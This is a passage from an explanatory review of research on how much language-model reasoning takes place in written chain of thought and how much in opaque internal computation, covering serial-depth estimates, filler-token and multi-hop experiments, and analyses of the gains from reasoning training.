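where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, the depth is 4,490. Making the text 1,024 times longer adds only 80 steps, because attention has to add up more numbers but can do so in a tree. This is also why filler tokens hardly increase serial depth. The largest model in the family, with 62 layers, has a depth of 11,662.

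Sheffield and colleagues, who did their work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use a similar measure with more powerful gates. Each gate can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, activation lists of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens, they get approximately

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

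The brackets mean rounding up. The formula comes mostly from the sums inside each layer. Four of these sums get longer as the activation lists do, and another runs over the whole text.

A hypothetical model with 60 layers, activation lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 to the depth, doubling the length of the activation lists adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

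If this model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its opaque serial depth is still 5,160, because each token breaks the chain of unreadable computation. If it instead feeds its final hidden activations back to the first layer 1,000 times without writing anything readable, as in Coconut, a method developed at Meta, the steps form one unbroken chain with a depth of 1,000 × 5,160, or about 5.2 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no model with public weights and an ordinary chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000.

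In an earlier version of the work, Redwood Research estimates that model depth has risen with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers enlarge models in the usual proportion, depth would grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

Companies rarely publish the details needed to calculate the depth of their best models. Pachocki has said that the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, has a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

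### Where the measure can mislead

The exact depth depends heavily on how researchers count it. Redwood Research gets 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490, because Redwood's gates can combine several operations and its calculation runs more of them in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, with both depths calculated the same way.

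Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than models that use them all. Their software gave a depth figure of 4,096 for one mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. Some of this difference must come from the mixture-of-experts model having fewer layers (28 instead of 48) and from the shorter text used in its calculation (512 tokens instead of about 128,000).

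Researchers also disagree about what counts as readable. Some methods feed a weighted mixture of several possible tokens into the next pass instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think these mixtures should count as readable, since they still consist of tokens and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues reject this because such mixtures never appear in the ordinary text a model learns from. For a response with 1,000 reasoning steps, this choice of definition changes the depth by a factor of 1,000.

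Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary tokens as readable even if training has turned the chain of thought into gibberish, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning. They chose this rule so that developers could work out a model's depth before training it.

The measure can also count steps that do very little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures, each about 100 steps deep, for a total of roughly 12,200 steps. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't contain sophisticated reasoning. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its definition of depth. It is more concerned about Kimi-K3, another model with public weights, whose depth comes from a different kind of attention. However, it thinks the same depth from ordinary layers would probably be more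 concerning still.

Most importantly for the split between text and internal computation, depth measures the maximum number of steps a model can take, not how well it uses those steps. Developers can train a model to do several of its written steps within a single pass, which could greatly improve its no-CoT answers without changing its opaque serial depth.

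## Answers with no text, with filler text and with written steps

A network's depth limits how many steps it can take in one pass, but researchers have to test a model to learn how much it can do within that limit. They compare its answers to the same problems when it responds immediately, after filler tokens or extra copies of the question, or after writing out real steps. They may also have it answer after text that resembles reasoning but is irrelevant, scrambled or wrong. If filler improves the answers, that suggests the extra computation helps, whereas if only real steps improve them, that suggests the content of the steps matters.

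### Competition problems, answered at once

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, gave a range of models 907 fairly easy competition problems. About two thirds came from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle-school students, and most of the rest came from Hungarian high-school competitions. He first showed each model ten other problems with only their answers, then asked for a number and nothing else. With Anthropic's models, he also began the reply with "Answer:", as Baherwani and colleagues did. For filler, he put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem.

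| What Claude Opus 4.5 had before its answer | Problems correct |
|---|---|
| The problem once | 45.2% |
| The problem, then the numbers from 1 to 300 | 51.0% |
| The problem five times | 51.2% |
| The problem, then up to 12,000 tokens of its own reasoning | 90.6% |

Opus 4.5 therefore solved half as many problems without written steps as with them. Filler recovered only a small part of the difference:

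(51.0 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) = 5.8 / 45.4 ≈ 13%

Repeating the problem also recovered about 13%. More filler didn't help much. Opus 4.5 scored 51.5% when it read the numbers up to 1,000 and 50.2% when it read them up to 3,000. The remaining 87% seems to need written steps.

Greenblatt compiled his own collection of maths problems because Opus 4.5 had probably memorised the better-known ones. On past AIME problems and two similar sets, it got 80–90% right with no written steps, and it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. On the new collection, it did worse as the problems got harder, as we would expect if it was working out the answers. Greenblatt thinks that more than 2% of the new problems or their answers may contain errors, so even a perfect solver would score below 100%.

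He also asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME. When it read each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those it had estimated at three to four minutes. By this measure, it can do roughly three and a half minutes of a strong student's work without writing anything. It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105), but not the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (8). However, no students were timed, and a model may well underestimate how long people need for problems it finds easy.

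No-CoT scores have risen a lot between generations of models. On the same problems, without filler or repeats, GPT-3.5 scored 10.9%, GPT-4 16.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 30.2% and Claude Opus 4 37.0%. Some of the rise may come from knowing more formulas or having seen similar problems, but none of it can come from writing longer solutions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.1%, although Greenblatt could not switch its reasoning off in the normal way. He measured a score with reasoning only for Opus 4.5, so we can't use these figures to divide the improvement between written text and internal computation.

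### Models that gain nothing from filler

Wei and colleagues found no benefit from filler in their experiment with dots, and neither did Lanham and colleagues (2023) when they replaced written reasoning with meaningless text. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's think dot by dot* (2024) that language models can learn to use filler on a narrow algorithmic task, but only with training designed to teach them. Greenblatt found newer models that benefited without such training, although many others he tested gained nothing.

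| Model | Problem once | Problem five times | Problem, then filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20.9% | 26.1% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Haiku 3 also showed no measurable gain. The earliest model to benefit was Claude Opus 3, which rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats. Skill at answering immediately doesn't fully explain which models benefit. Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 had the same score without repeats, but repeats added five points for Sonnet 3.5 and nothing for GPT-5.1, a much newer model. Greenblatt thinks there is a fairly sharp threshold of ability, only loosely related to the no-CoT score. With repeats, models above it can solve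 problems that take humans about 1.3 times as long.

One reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that the extra text might help only by signalling to the model that someone expects a correct answer, and not by allowing more computation. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by changing the wording of the prompt. His usual prompt, which says that the filler gives extra space to process the problem, scored 51.1% in this run. The score was 50.4% when he left the explanation out and 51.1% when he called the filler "distractor tokens". When he promised filler but didn't supply any, the score fell to 45.8%, almost the same as when he neither promised nor supplied it. Rows of dots and 300 words of dummy Latin also worked about as well as counting. This is good evidence that the tokens themselves matter, at least for Opus 4.5, the only model on which he tried the different wordings.

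Nobody running these tests looked inside the network to see what it does with the filler. Greenblatt called the result very basic metacognition, because the model has to choose what to compute at each meaningless token, but he later said he should probably have used another word. A reader suggested that the network might be trying several approaches in parallel, which would slightly raise the chance that one of them works. Repeating the problem may also help because a model can attend only to earlier text. When it first reads the start of a problem, it can't take the end into account, but on the second reading it can. That might be why Qwen3 235B gained from repeats but hardly at all from filler.

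### Arithmetic in a fixed order

Greenblatt also generated 3,000 arithmetic problems, each with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means dividing and rounding down. The longest chain of steps starts with −35 × 23 = −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, and multiplying by −68 gives 1836. Then −65 − 1836 = −1901. The first bracket, 77 − −56 = 133, can be worked out at any time, and 133 − −1901 = 2034. Five of the six operations have to happen in order.

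Opus 4.5 got 46.2% of these right when each problem appeared once in the prompt and 60.4% when it appeared ten times. On a sample of 600 problems, filler that counted to 100 raised its score from 46.8% to 58.7%. These gains are about twice as large as on the competition problems, even though arithmetic like this is mostly serial and filler adds almost no serial depth. The five steps may fit into the network's layers without filler, and the extra positions could make each step more reliable. Greenblatt makes a similar point.

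Some models did no better on arithmetic with extra text, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse, falling from 15.7% to 13.5% with ten repeats. Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% without extra text, 68.3% with repeats and 31.8% with filler. The drop with filler may not mean much, because Greenblatt had to trick Gemini into skipping its reasoning and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. In his later tests, some amounts of filler and repeats made responses with reasoning much more common.

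The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, so Greenblatt's results don't show whether filler helps only with the arithmetic or also with the rest of the work, such as finding an approach.

### Two and three facts in a row

Recalling a chain of facts is a cleaner test of steps that depend on one another. For example, a model asked to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died must first recall that he died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which they could not have seen together before. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

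Greenblatt used only real facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), because models seem to handle facts from their main training differently from facts added later. He chose unrelated facts so that no text was likely to contain the whole chain. He also chose questions with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%.

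| | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler to 300 | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-fact questions and 3.9% of three-fact questions correctly, and no model did much better than chance with four facts. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% correctly across all chain lengths. If Gemini 3 Pro would do about as well with reasoning, filler text closed about 28% of the gap between its accuracy with and without reasoning on two-fact questions (14 of 51 points). That is roughly twice the share that filler closed for Opus 4.5 on competition problems.

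The Gemini figures depend on Greenblatt's workaround for a model whose reasoning he couldn't turn off. He reached Gemini through another company's service, which might have failed to pass on some hidden reasoning, and he puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. The model's failure on the four-fact questions supports the results, because it should have passed them with hidden reasoning. Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5, so better reasoning models don't always recall chains of facts better. Greenblatt suggests that Opus 4.5, which costs a third as much, may be smaller.

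Models seem to have more trouble retrieving facts than connecting them. Opus 4.5 correctly recalled 99.7% of the facts when asked about them one at a time. When Greenblatt put tables of all the possible facts in the prompt and repeated everything, the model could look facts up instead of recalling them from its weights, and it answered all the two- and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step questions correctly. This fits with Biran and colleagues' finding that models often retrieve the first fact too late.

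Another of his tests compares recalling two facts in parallel with recalling them in sequence. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. One of Gao's test questions was the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0%. When the question asked instead for the *name* of the element whose atomic number is the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. A network can recall both numbers at once in the same layers, but it can recall the name only after computing the sum.

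### When the question needs only one fact

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B all recalled more facts with reasoning on. It's less obvious why written reasoning should help here, because a question like "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" leaves nothing to work out. The paper used two sets of 1,000 questions. In the set that labelled which questions needed several steps, those questions gained no more from reasoning than simple ones did.

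To find out how much of this came from extra computation, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer again.

| | Reasoning off | "Let me think." repeated | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

The meaningless text recovered 77% of the gain from ordinary reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified (5.6 of 7.3 points) and 87% on EntityQuestions (9.7 of 11.2 points), compared with 13% for filler on Greenblatt's competition problems. These shares are rough because the figures for ordinary reasoning come from a separate analysis in the same paper. They also include any benefit from being in thinking mode, for which the model may have had more training. To check for this, the team also tried writing "Let me think." just once. The longer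 text consistently did better, so at least some of the gain came from the extra computation. In the Pennington example, Gemini gave the right year, 2018, with its own reasoning and with the long meaningless text, but was wrong with reasoning off (it answered 2019) and with the short text.

Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the benefit to the content of the reasoning. The main reason for the difference is that they don't focus on a model's first answer. They let it answer a question up to 100 times and measure pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. Their summary of the benefit is

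Ω = Σₖ *k* × (onₖ − offₖ)/offₖ ÷ Σₖ *k*

where onₖ and offₖ are the pass@*k* scores with reasoning on and off, and *k* runs from 1 to 100. The 100-answer score has 100 times the weight of the one-answer score, which makes up only 1/5,050 of the total. Ω therefore measures which answers a model can reach at all, much more than how often it is right the first time. By this measure, meaningless text helped up to a point and then became useless or harmful. On SimpleQA-Verified the benefit grew until the text was about 2,000 tokens long and shrank beyond that, and no length did as well as real reasoning.

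The missing part seems to be related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. The researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and showed the model the remaining short list with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain and worked far better than meaningless text of the same length. For example, with reasoning off, Gemini gave the wrong answer when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly when given a list of the first nine. When meaningless text replaced the list, it named the seventh king.

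Facts that a model supplies for itself can also be false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between responses to the same question.

### Irrelevant, scrambled and incorrect text

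Written steps could help partly because they look like reasoning, for example by putting the network into a more careful state. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, using three open models from the Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions in 14 subject areas). After a model wrote its reasoning, the researchers replaced it with other text of the same length and made the model choose an answer immediately.

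| Text before the answer | Change from answering at once, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Well-formed reasoning about the wrong question was the worst of the four, so the form of the text does not explain the gain. Scrambled text still helped somewhat, perhaps because a model can pick out the important words or the letter of the answer. A complete chain of thought often ends by stating its answer, as the paper's example from gpt-oss-20b does, so the model only has to copy it. That makes the comparison with random tokens a slightly unfair test of how much the individual steps contribute. When the researchers cut the reasoning off earlier, accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning they kept, and rose fastest over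 the last 40%. This could be because the model reached the solution there or because it had begun to state its answer.

Random tokens barely helped these models, while counting to 300 helped Opus 4.5. The two results are compatible, since most of the models Ballon and colleagues tested are small, and Greenblatt found no clear gain from filler even in a much larger Qwen3 model. Random tokens may also disrupt a network more than a familiar sequence of numbers does.

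Ballon and colleagues also gave stronger models the beginning of reasoning that had led a weaker model towards a wrong answer. Given the first fifth of this reasoning on GPQA Diamond questions, the stronger models were right in 21–34% of cases if they had to answer at once and in 43–68% if they could continue writing. Given the first four fifths, the ranges fell to 16–25% and 26–50%. Further steps can correct earlier ones, but correction gets harder as the bad reasoning gets longer.

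A single false step in a written solution can make a model much less accurate. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, gave models correct worked solutions to GSM8K problems and replaced one step with an incorrect one. Accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions, models given a corrupted solution were right only about half the time and scored 9 to 34 points lower than models that answered immediately with no text.

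### Nineteen words of steps

Useful steps can be very short. In another experiment, Wang and Reid had Qwen3-32B write up correct GSM8K solutions at several lengths. They removed the end of each solution so that a model couldn't copy the answer, then had six models finish the sentence "The answer is". The shortest versions, which averaged 19 words, raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. Wang and Reid also padded the short versions to about 119 words with fluent text unrelated to the problem, and compared them with fuller solutions of about 139 words.

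| Model | Effect of padding the short steps | Advantage of fuller steps over padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 points | +24.7 points |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Padding made little difference to any model except Mistral-7B, while fuller explanations helped every model, and helped the weakest most. Because the models received steps from a correct solution, the experiment measures how well they use good steps. Coming up with those steps is often harder and may take far more than 19 words.

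Models may also react oddly to text that they didn't write. Wang and Reid's main experiment avoids this problem by using only the models' own solutions. They had 25 models solve each problem many times, then paired shorter solutions with ones that were at least 50% longer but followed the same plan, according to an AI judge. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the longer solutions of 13 separately trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate on average, which is close to no difference.

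Long solutions look much worse than short ones if researchers don't match the plans, because models write more when they have trouble solving a problem. Matching the plans removes nearly all of that effect, but it also means the experiment can't show what a model gains by writing more to try a different plan. Trying different plans seems to be one of the main things reasoning training teaches.

Longer solutions did help five models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points on average, and some non-reasoning models on the easier GSM8K problems, including Mistral-7B by 7.9 points. Wang and Reid examined the extra tokens in the DeepSeek-trained models' solutions. Checking a result or substituting it back into the problem was more common in pairs where the longer solution did better, while restating and elaborating made no difference.

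Wording still matters when the numbers are missing. Replacing every number with a placeholder typically made the advantage of long solutions over short ones about three times as large. Without its numbers, a short solution such as "6 + 8 = 14" contains almost nothing, while a long one still describes someone who had some toys and bought more.

### Tasks that gain and tasks that don't

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less with other tasks. Reasoning models were not yet common then, and Gekhman and colleagues have since shown that reasoning can also help with plain factual recall. But more text is not always better. On StrategyQA, two of the four models that Wang and Reid tested with ready-made solutions scored about four points lower with detailed solutions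 than with short ones.

Longer text can help one model and hurt a closely related one. Wang and Reid also rewrote models' own solutions at two lengths and hid the numbers. In a task that involved tracking a coin as people flipped it, the longer version raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16 points and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 21. Reasoning about the answer can also lead models to abandon a right answer they started with, as happened on 7–11% of the GPQA Diamond questions in Ballon and colleagues' experiments.

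The benefit can also vary within a single task. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some blocked in each round, and then has to say which button is different.

Each red result makes a button 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely, relative to the others, to be the special one, and each green result makes it 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. After three reds from button A and no results from the others, the probability that A is special is 1.8³/(1.8³ + 3) ≈ 66%. A single green then lowers it to about 28%, close to the starting 25%. A player who remembers only that A "was mostly red" will often choose wrongly.

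The best possible strategy wins 67.8% of games, and people won about 61%. To see why players lost games, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best conclusion from the results that player had collected. The remaining gap to 67.8% came from poor choices of which buttons to try. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor button choices by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but all were still worse at choosing which button to try.

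With extended reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens to choose buttons and 2,000 to 5,000 to make the final decision, yet the button choices benefited less. This may be partly because there was less to gain, since models differed less in how well they chose buttons. The comparison was also between high and low reasoning effort, so the models may have written some steps in both conditions. Even so, the result is hard to explain if each extra token adds a similar amount of useful computation. Guiomar and colleagues found in samples of the reasoning that, before the final decision, models often went back over the evidence and combined it explicitly. The same calculation would also have identified the best button to try next, which in this game is always the available button most likely to be special.

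## How much of the gain from reasoning training comes from longer text

Reasoning training makes a model's answers better and longer. To find out how much of the improvement depends on the extra length, researchers need to compare a reasoning model with its base model, but companies seldom say which model that was. Two analyses from 2025 rely on the guess that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 plus reasoning training. Longer reasoning accounts for about half of the improvement in one analysis, and for between 63% and 92% in the other, depending on the test.

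### Turning scores into training compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the first split in August 2025. They measured the improvement in equivalent compute, based on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They call the result a compute-equivalent gain. They began with OpenAI's models:

1. They collected test scores and training compute for the GPT series and fitted an S-shaped curve, *f*, that predicts the score from the compute.
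2. They chose a reasoning model and its likely base, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
3. They read the curve backwards to find how much pre-training compute would have produced o1's score.
4. They divided that amount by the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4o.

In symbols,

gain = *f*⁻¹(score of the reasoning model) / (training compute of the base model)

On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 helped about as much as pre-training GPT-4o with nine times the compute would have. Ho and Berg think it probably added less than 20% to the total compute actually used.

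With Claude, they could also separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking, because Sonnet 3.7 works with thinking on or off. They attributed the gain from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off to training. The gain from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7 with thinking on was larger, and dividing it by the first gain gives the part that comes from longer thinking. The overall gain was between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10, and the two parts were roughly equal. Because the parts multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 × 3.2.

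Ho and Berg acknowledge several weaknesses in this method. They had few models to fit the curve to, and some of those models may have been trained on the test questions. The later GPT models also had better designs as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and probably understates the gain from reasoning. The split also depends on how long Sonnet 3.7 is allowed to think, since larger limits generally gave larger gains.

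The gain also varied by subject. With its longest thinking setting, Sonnet 3.7 gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, measured in equivalent compute. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the tests for which Epoch AI had a suitable pair of models. For example, they improved little at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. Ho and Berg suggest that developers find it easier to train models on tasks whose answers a program can check.

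### The same models at equal length

People who think reasoning training makes models smarter often point out that reasoning models beat their base models even with thinking off. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, responded to this argument in October 2025 by reusing Epoch AI's data. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, using a logarithmic scale for the tokens. The points lay close to a straight line:

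score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

He then added Sonnet 3.5 to the chart and measured how far below the line it fell. That gap is an estimate of how much better the trained model would do if its answers were no longer than its predecessor's. The rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers.

On MATH level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, Sonnet 3.5 was 6 points below the line. Sonnet 3.7's longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, and the line rose another 28 points over that range. Longer text therefore accounted for 28 of the 34 points of total improvement, or 82%. Since log₁₀ 30 is about 1.48, the slope is 28/1.48 ≈ 19 points for each tenfold increase in length.

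| Test | Training, at equal length | More tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A straight line can't fit scores over the whole range, because they stop at 0% and 100%. This matters most for the mock AIME, where Sonnet 3.5 started near 0%. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and with every one the benefit from training remained much smaller than the benefit from longer text.

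The other objection is that Sonnet 3.7 may have had a better base model than Sonnet 3.5. Ord replies that this would strengthen his conclusion, because some of the points he credits to training would come from the better base. He is right about the gap at equal length, but a better base might also make long reasoning more productive, and his method would credit that improvement to the extra tokens.

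### Why the two splits disagree

Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5 even with thinking off. Ho and Berg mention this as a source of uncertainty, but in their calculation they attribute all of the improvement with thinking off to training. Ord attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to longer text.

By Ord's line for MATH level 5, two to three times as many tokens should add between about 6 points (19 × log₁₀ 2) and 9 points (19 × log₁₀ 3). If we credit these points to training, its contribution rises from 6 points to between 12 and 15, or from 18% of the improvement to 34–44%. The same rough calculation credits training with 27–37% of the improvement on the mock AIME and 56–67% on GPQA Diamond. These shares fall on both sides of 50%, so the extra text in Sonnet 3.7's ordinary answers seems to explain much of the disagreement.

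Training's share of the improvement also depends on whether it is measured in points or in compute, because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the bottom, where a few points correspond to a lot of compute. Suppose Sonnet 3.5 had scored 5% on the mock AIME. Using Ord's figures, training would raise the score to 9%, and longer text would then raise it to 54%. Training therefore contributes 8% of the improvement in points. On a standard logistic curve, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Training raises the log-odds from −2.94 to −2.31, and longer text raises them to 0.16, so training contributes 0.63 of the total 3.10, or about 20%.

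Neither analysis measures the internal gain, because neither includes answers given without written reasoning. Both versions of Sonnet wrote out solutions even without a thinking block. At equal length, Sonnet 3.7 may have done better because it computed more within each forward pass or because it wrote more useful steps, and the gain from better steps would still come from text. Ord's attribution of 82% of the gain on MATH level 5 to longer text therefore doesn't imply that the other 18% was internal.

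The 28 points from longer text also depend partly on training. Ord says that training taught the model to use much longer reasoning productively, and Sonnet 3.5 might have gained little from writing 30 times as much. This is the interaction between training and writing from the two-by-two table, and his method attributes all of it to the longer text.

### Reasoning models with an empty thinking block

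Ord had to estimate how Sonnet 3.7 would do with shorter answers. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this directly in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on text that DeepSeek-R1 had written. They filled in its thinking block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and the model went straight to writing a solution.

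On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, the model did about as well without its usual thinking as with it, while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five tests, which covered mathematics and programming, it was less accurate on the first attempt without that thinking, but it caught up when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of up to 64 attempts was right. It still used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens per attempt on those tests.

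Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, a model with the same architecture but no special training in reasoning. Even with an empty thinking block, the reasoning model did much better than Qwen-32B-Instruct on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, so much of what it had learned was useful even in fairly short solutions. On two other mathematics tests, though, Qwen-32B-Instruct caught up when it had enough attempts.

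The paper's best-known result comes from limiting both methods to the same number of tokens. On the 2023 AMC, an easier competition than the AIME, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with thinking when limited to 700 tokens. But when thinking, the model usually begins with a long search for an approach, so the limit would often have forced it to give a final answer in the middle of that search. With about 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on the first attempt.

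Several short attempts can also replace one long one. On a set of olympiad problems, Ma and colleagues had a model make many attempts in parallel without thinking first, then used the model's own confidence to choose among the answers. This scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for a single attempt with unlimited thinking, and took about a ninth of the time. The model still wrote a lot of text, but it was spread across independent attempts, none of which needed a very long chain of steps.

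Thinking seems to be worth the extra text mainly on hard problems. *AdaptThink* (2025) repeats the experiment with a smaller DeepSeek-trained model and a completely empty thinking block, generating 16 answers to each problem with thinking and 16 without. Thinking helped noticeably only on the hard problems, and going straight to the solution was often better on simple ones.

But an empty thinking block doesn't guarantee a short answer. On LiveCodeBench, emptying the block barely reduced how many tokens Ma and colleagues' model wrote, and thinking kept its advantage even with a small token budget. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the 2024 AIME problems with thinking on, writing an average of 11,394 tokens. With thinking off, it solved 24% but still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens, which is enough for a lot of reasoning.

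Training can make this problem worse. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes a model trained with thinking off and no limit on answer length. Its answers became nearly as long as those it wrote with thinking on. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the improvement from such training to the model using behaviour with thinking off that it already had in thinking mode. A rise in scores with thinking off, such as the one Ho and Berg credited to training, may therefore come partly from reasoning that has moved into the answer.

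### When training makes the text shorter

Reasoning training usually lengthens a model's answers, but a strict limit on length can have the opposite effect. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, gave three small models more reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The models could already reason at length. During this training, though, an answer that reached the token limit before it was finished earned nothing. The researchers then tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with limits of different sizes. One run with Qwen3.5-4B and a training limit of about 8,000 tokens gave these scores:

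| Token limit in the test | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The training helped a lot at small token limits and hurt at large ones, so its measured effect depends on the limit at which we compare the models. The old model scored 9.2% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and the new one scored 56.5% with a limit of 64,000, a gain of 47.3 points. If we add training first, it contributes 41.2 points and the higher limit contributes 6.1. If we raise the limit first, that contributes 69.6 points and training then takes away 22.3.

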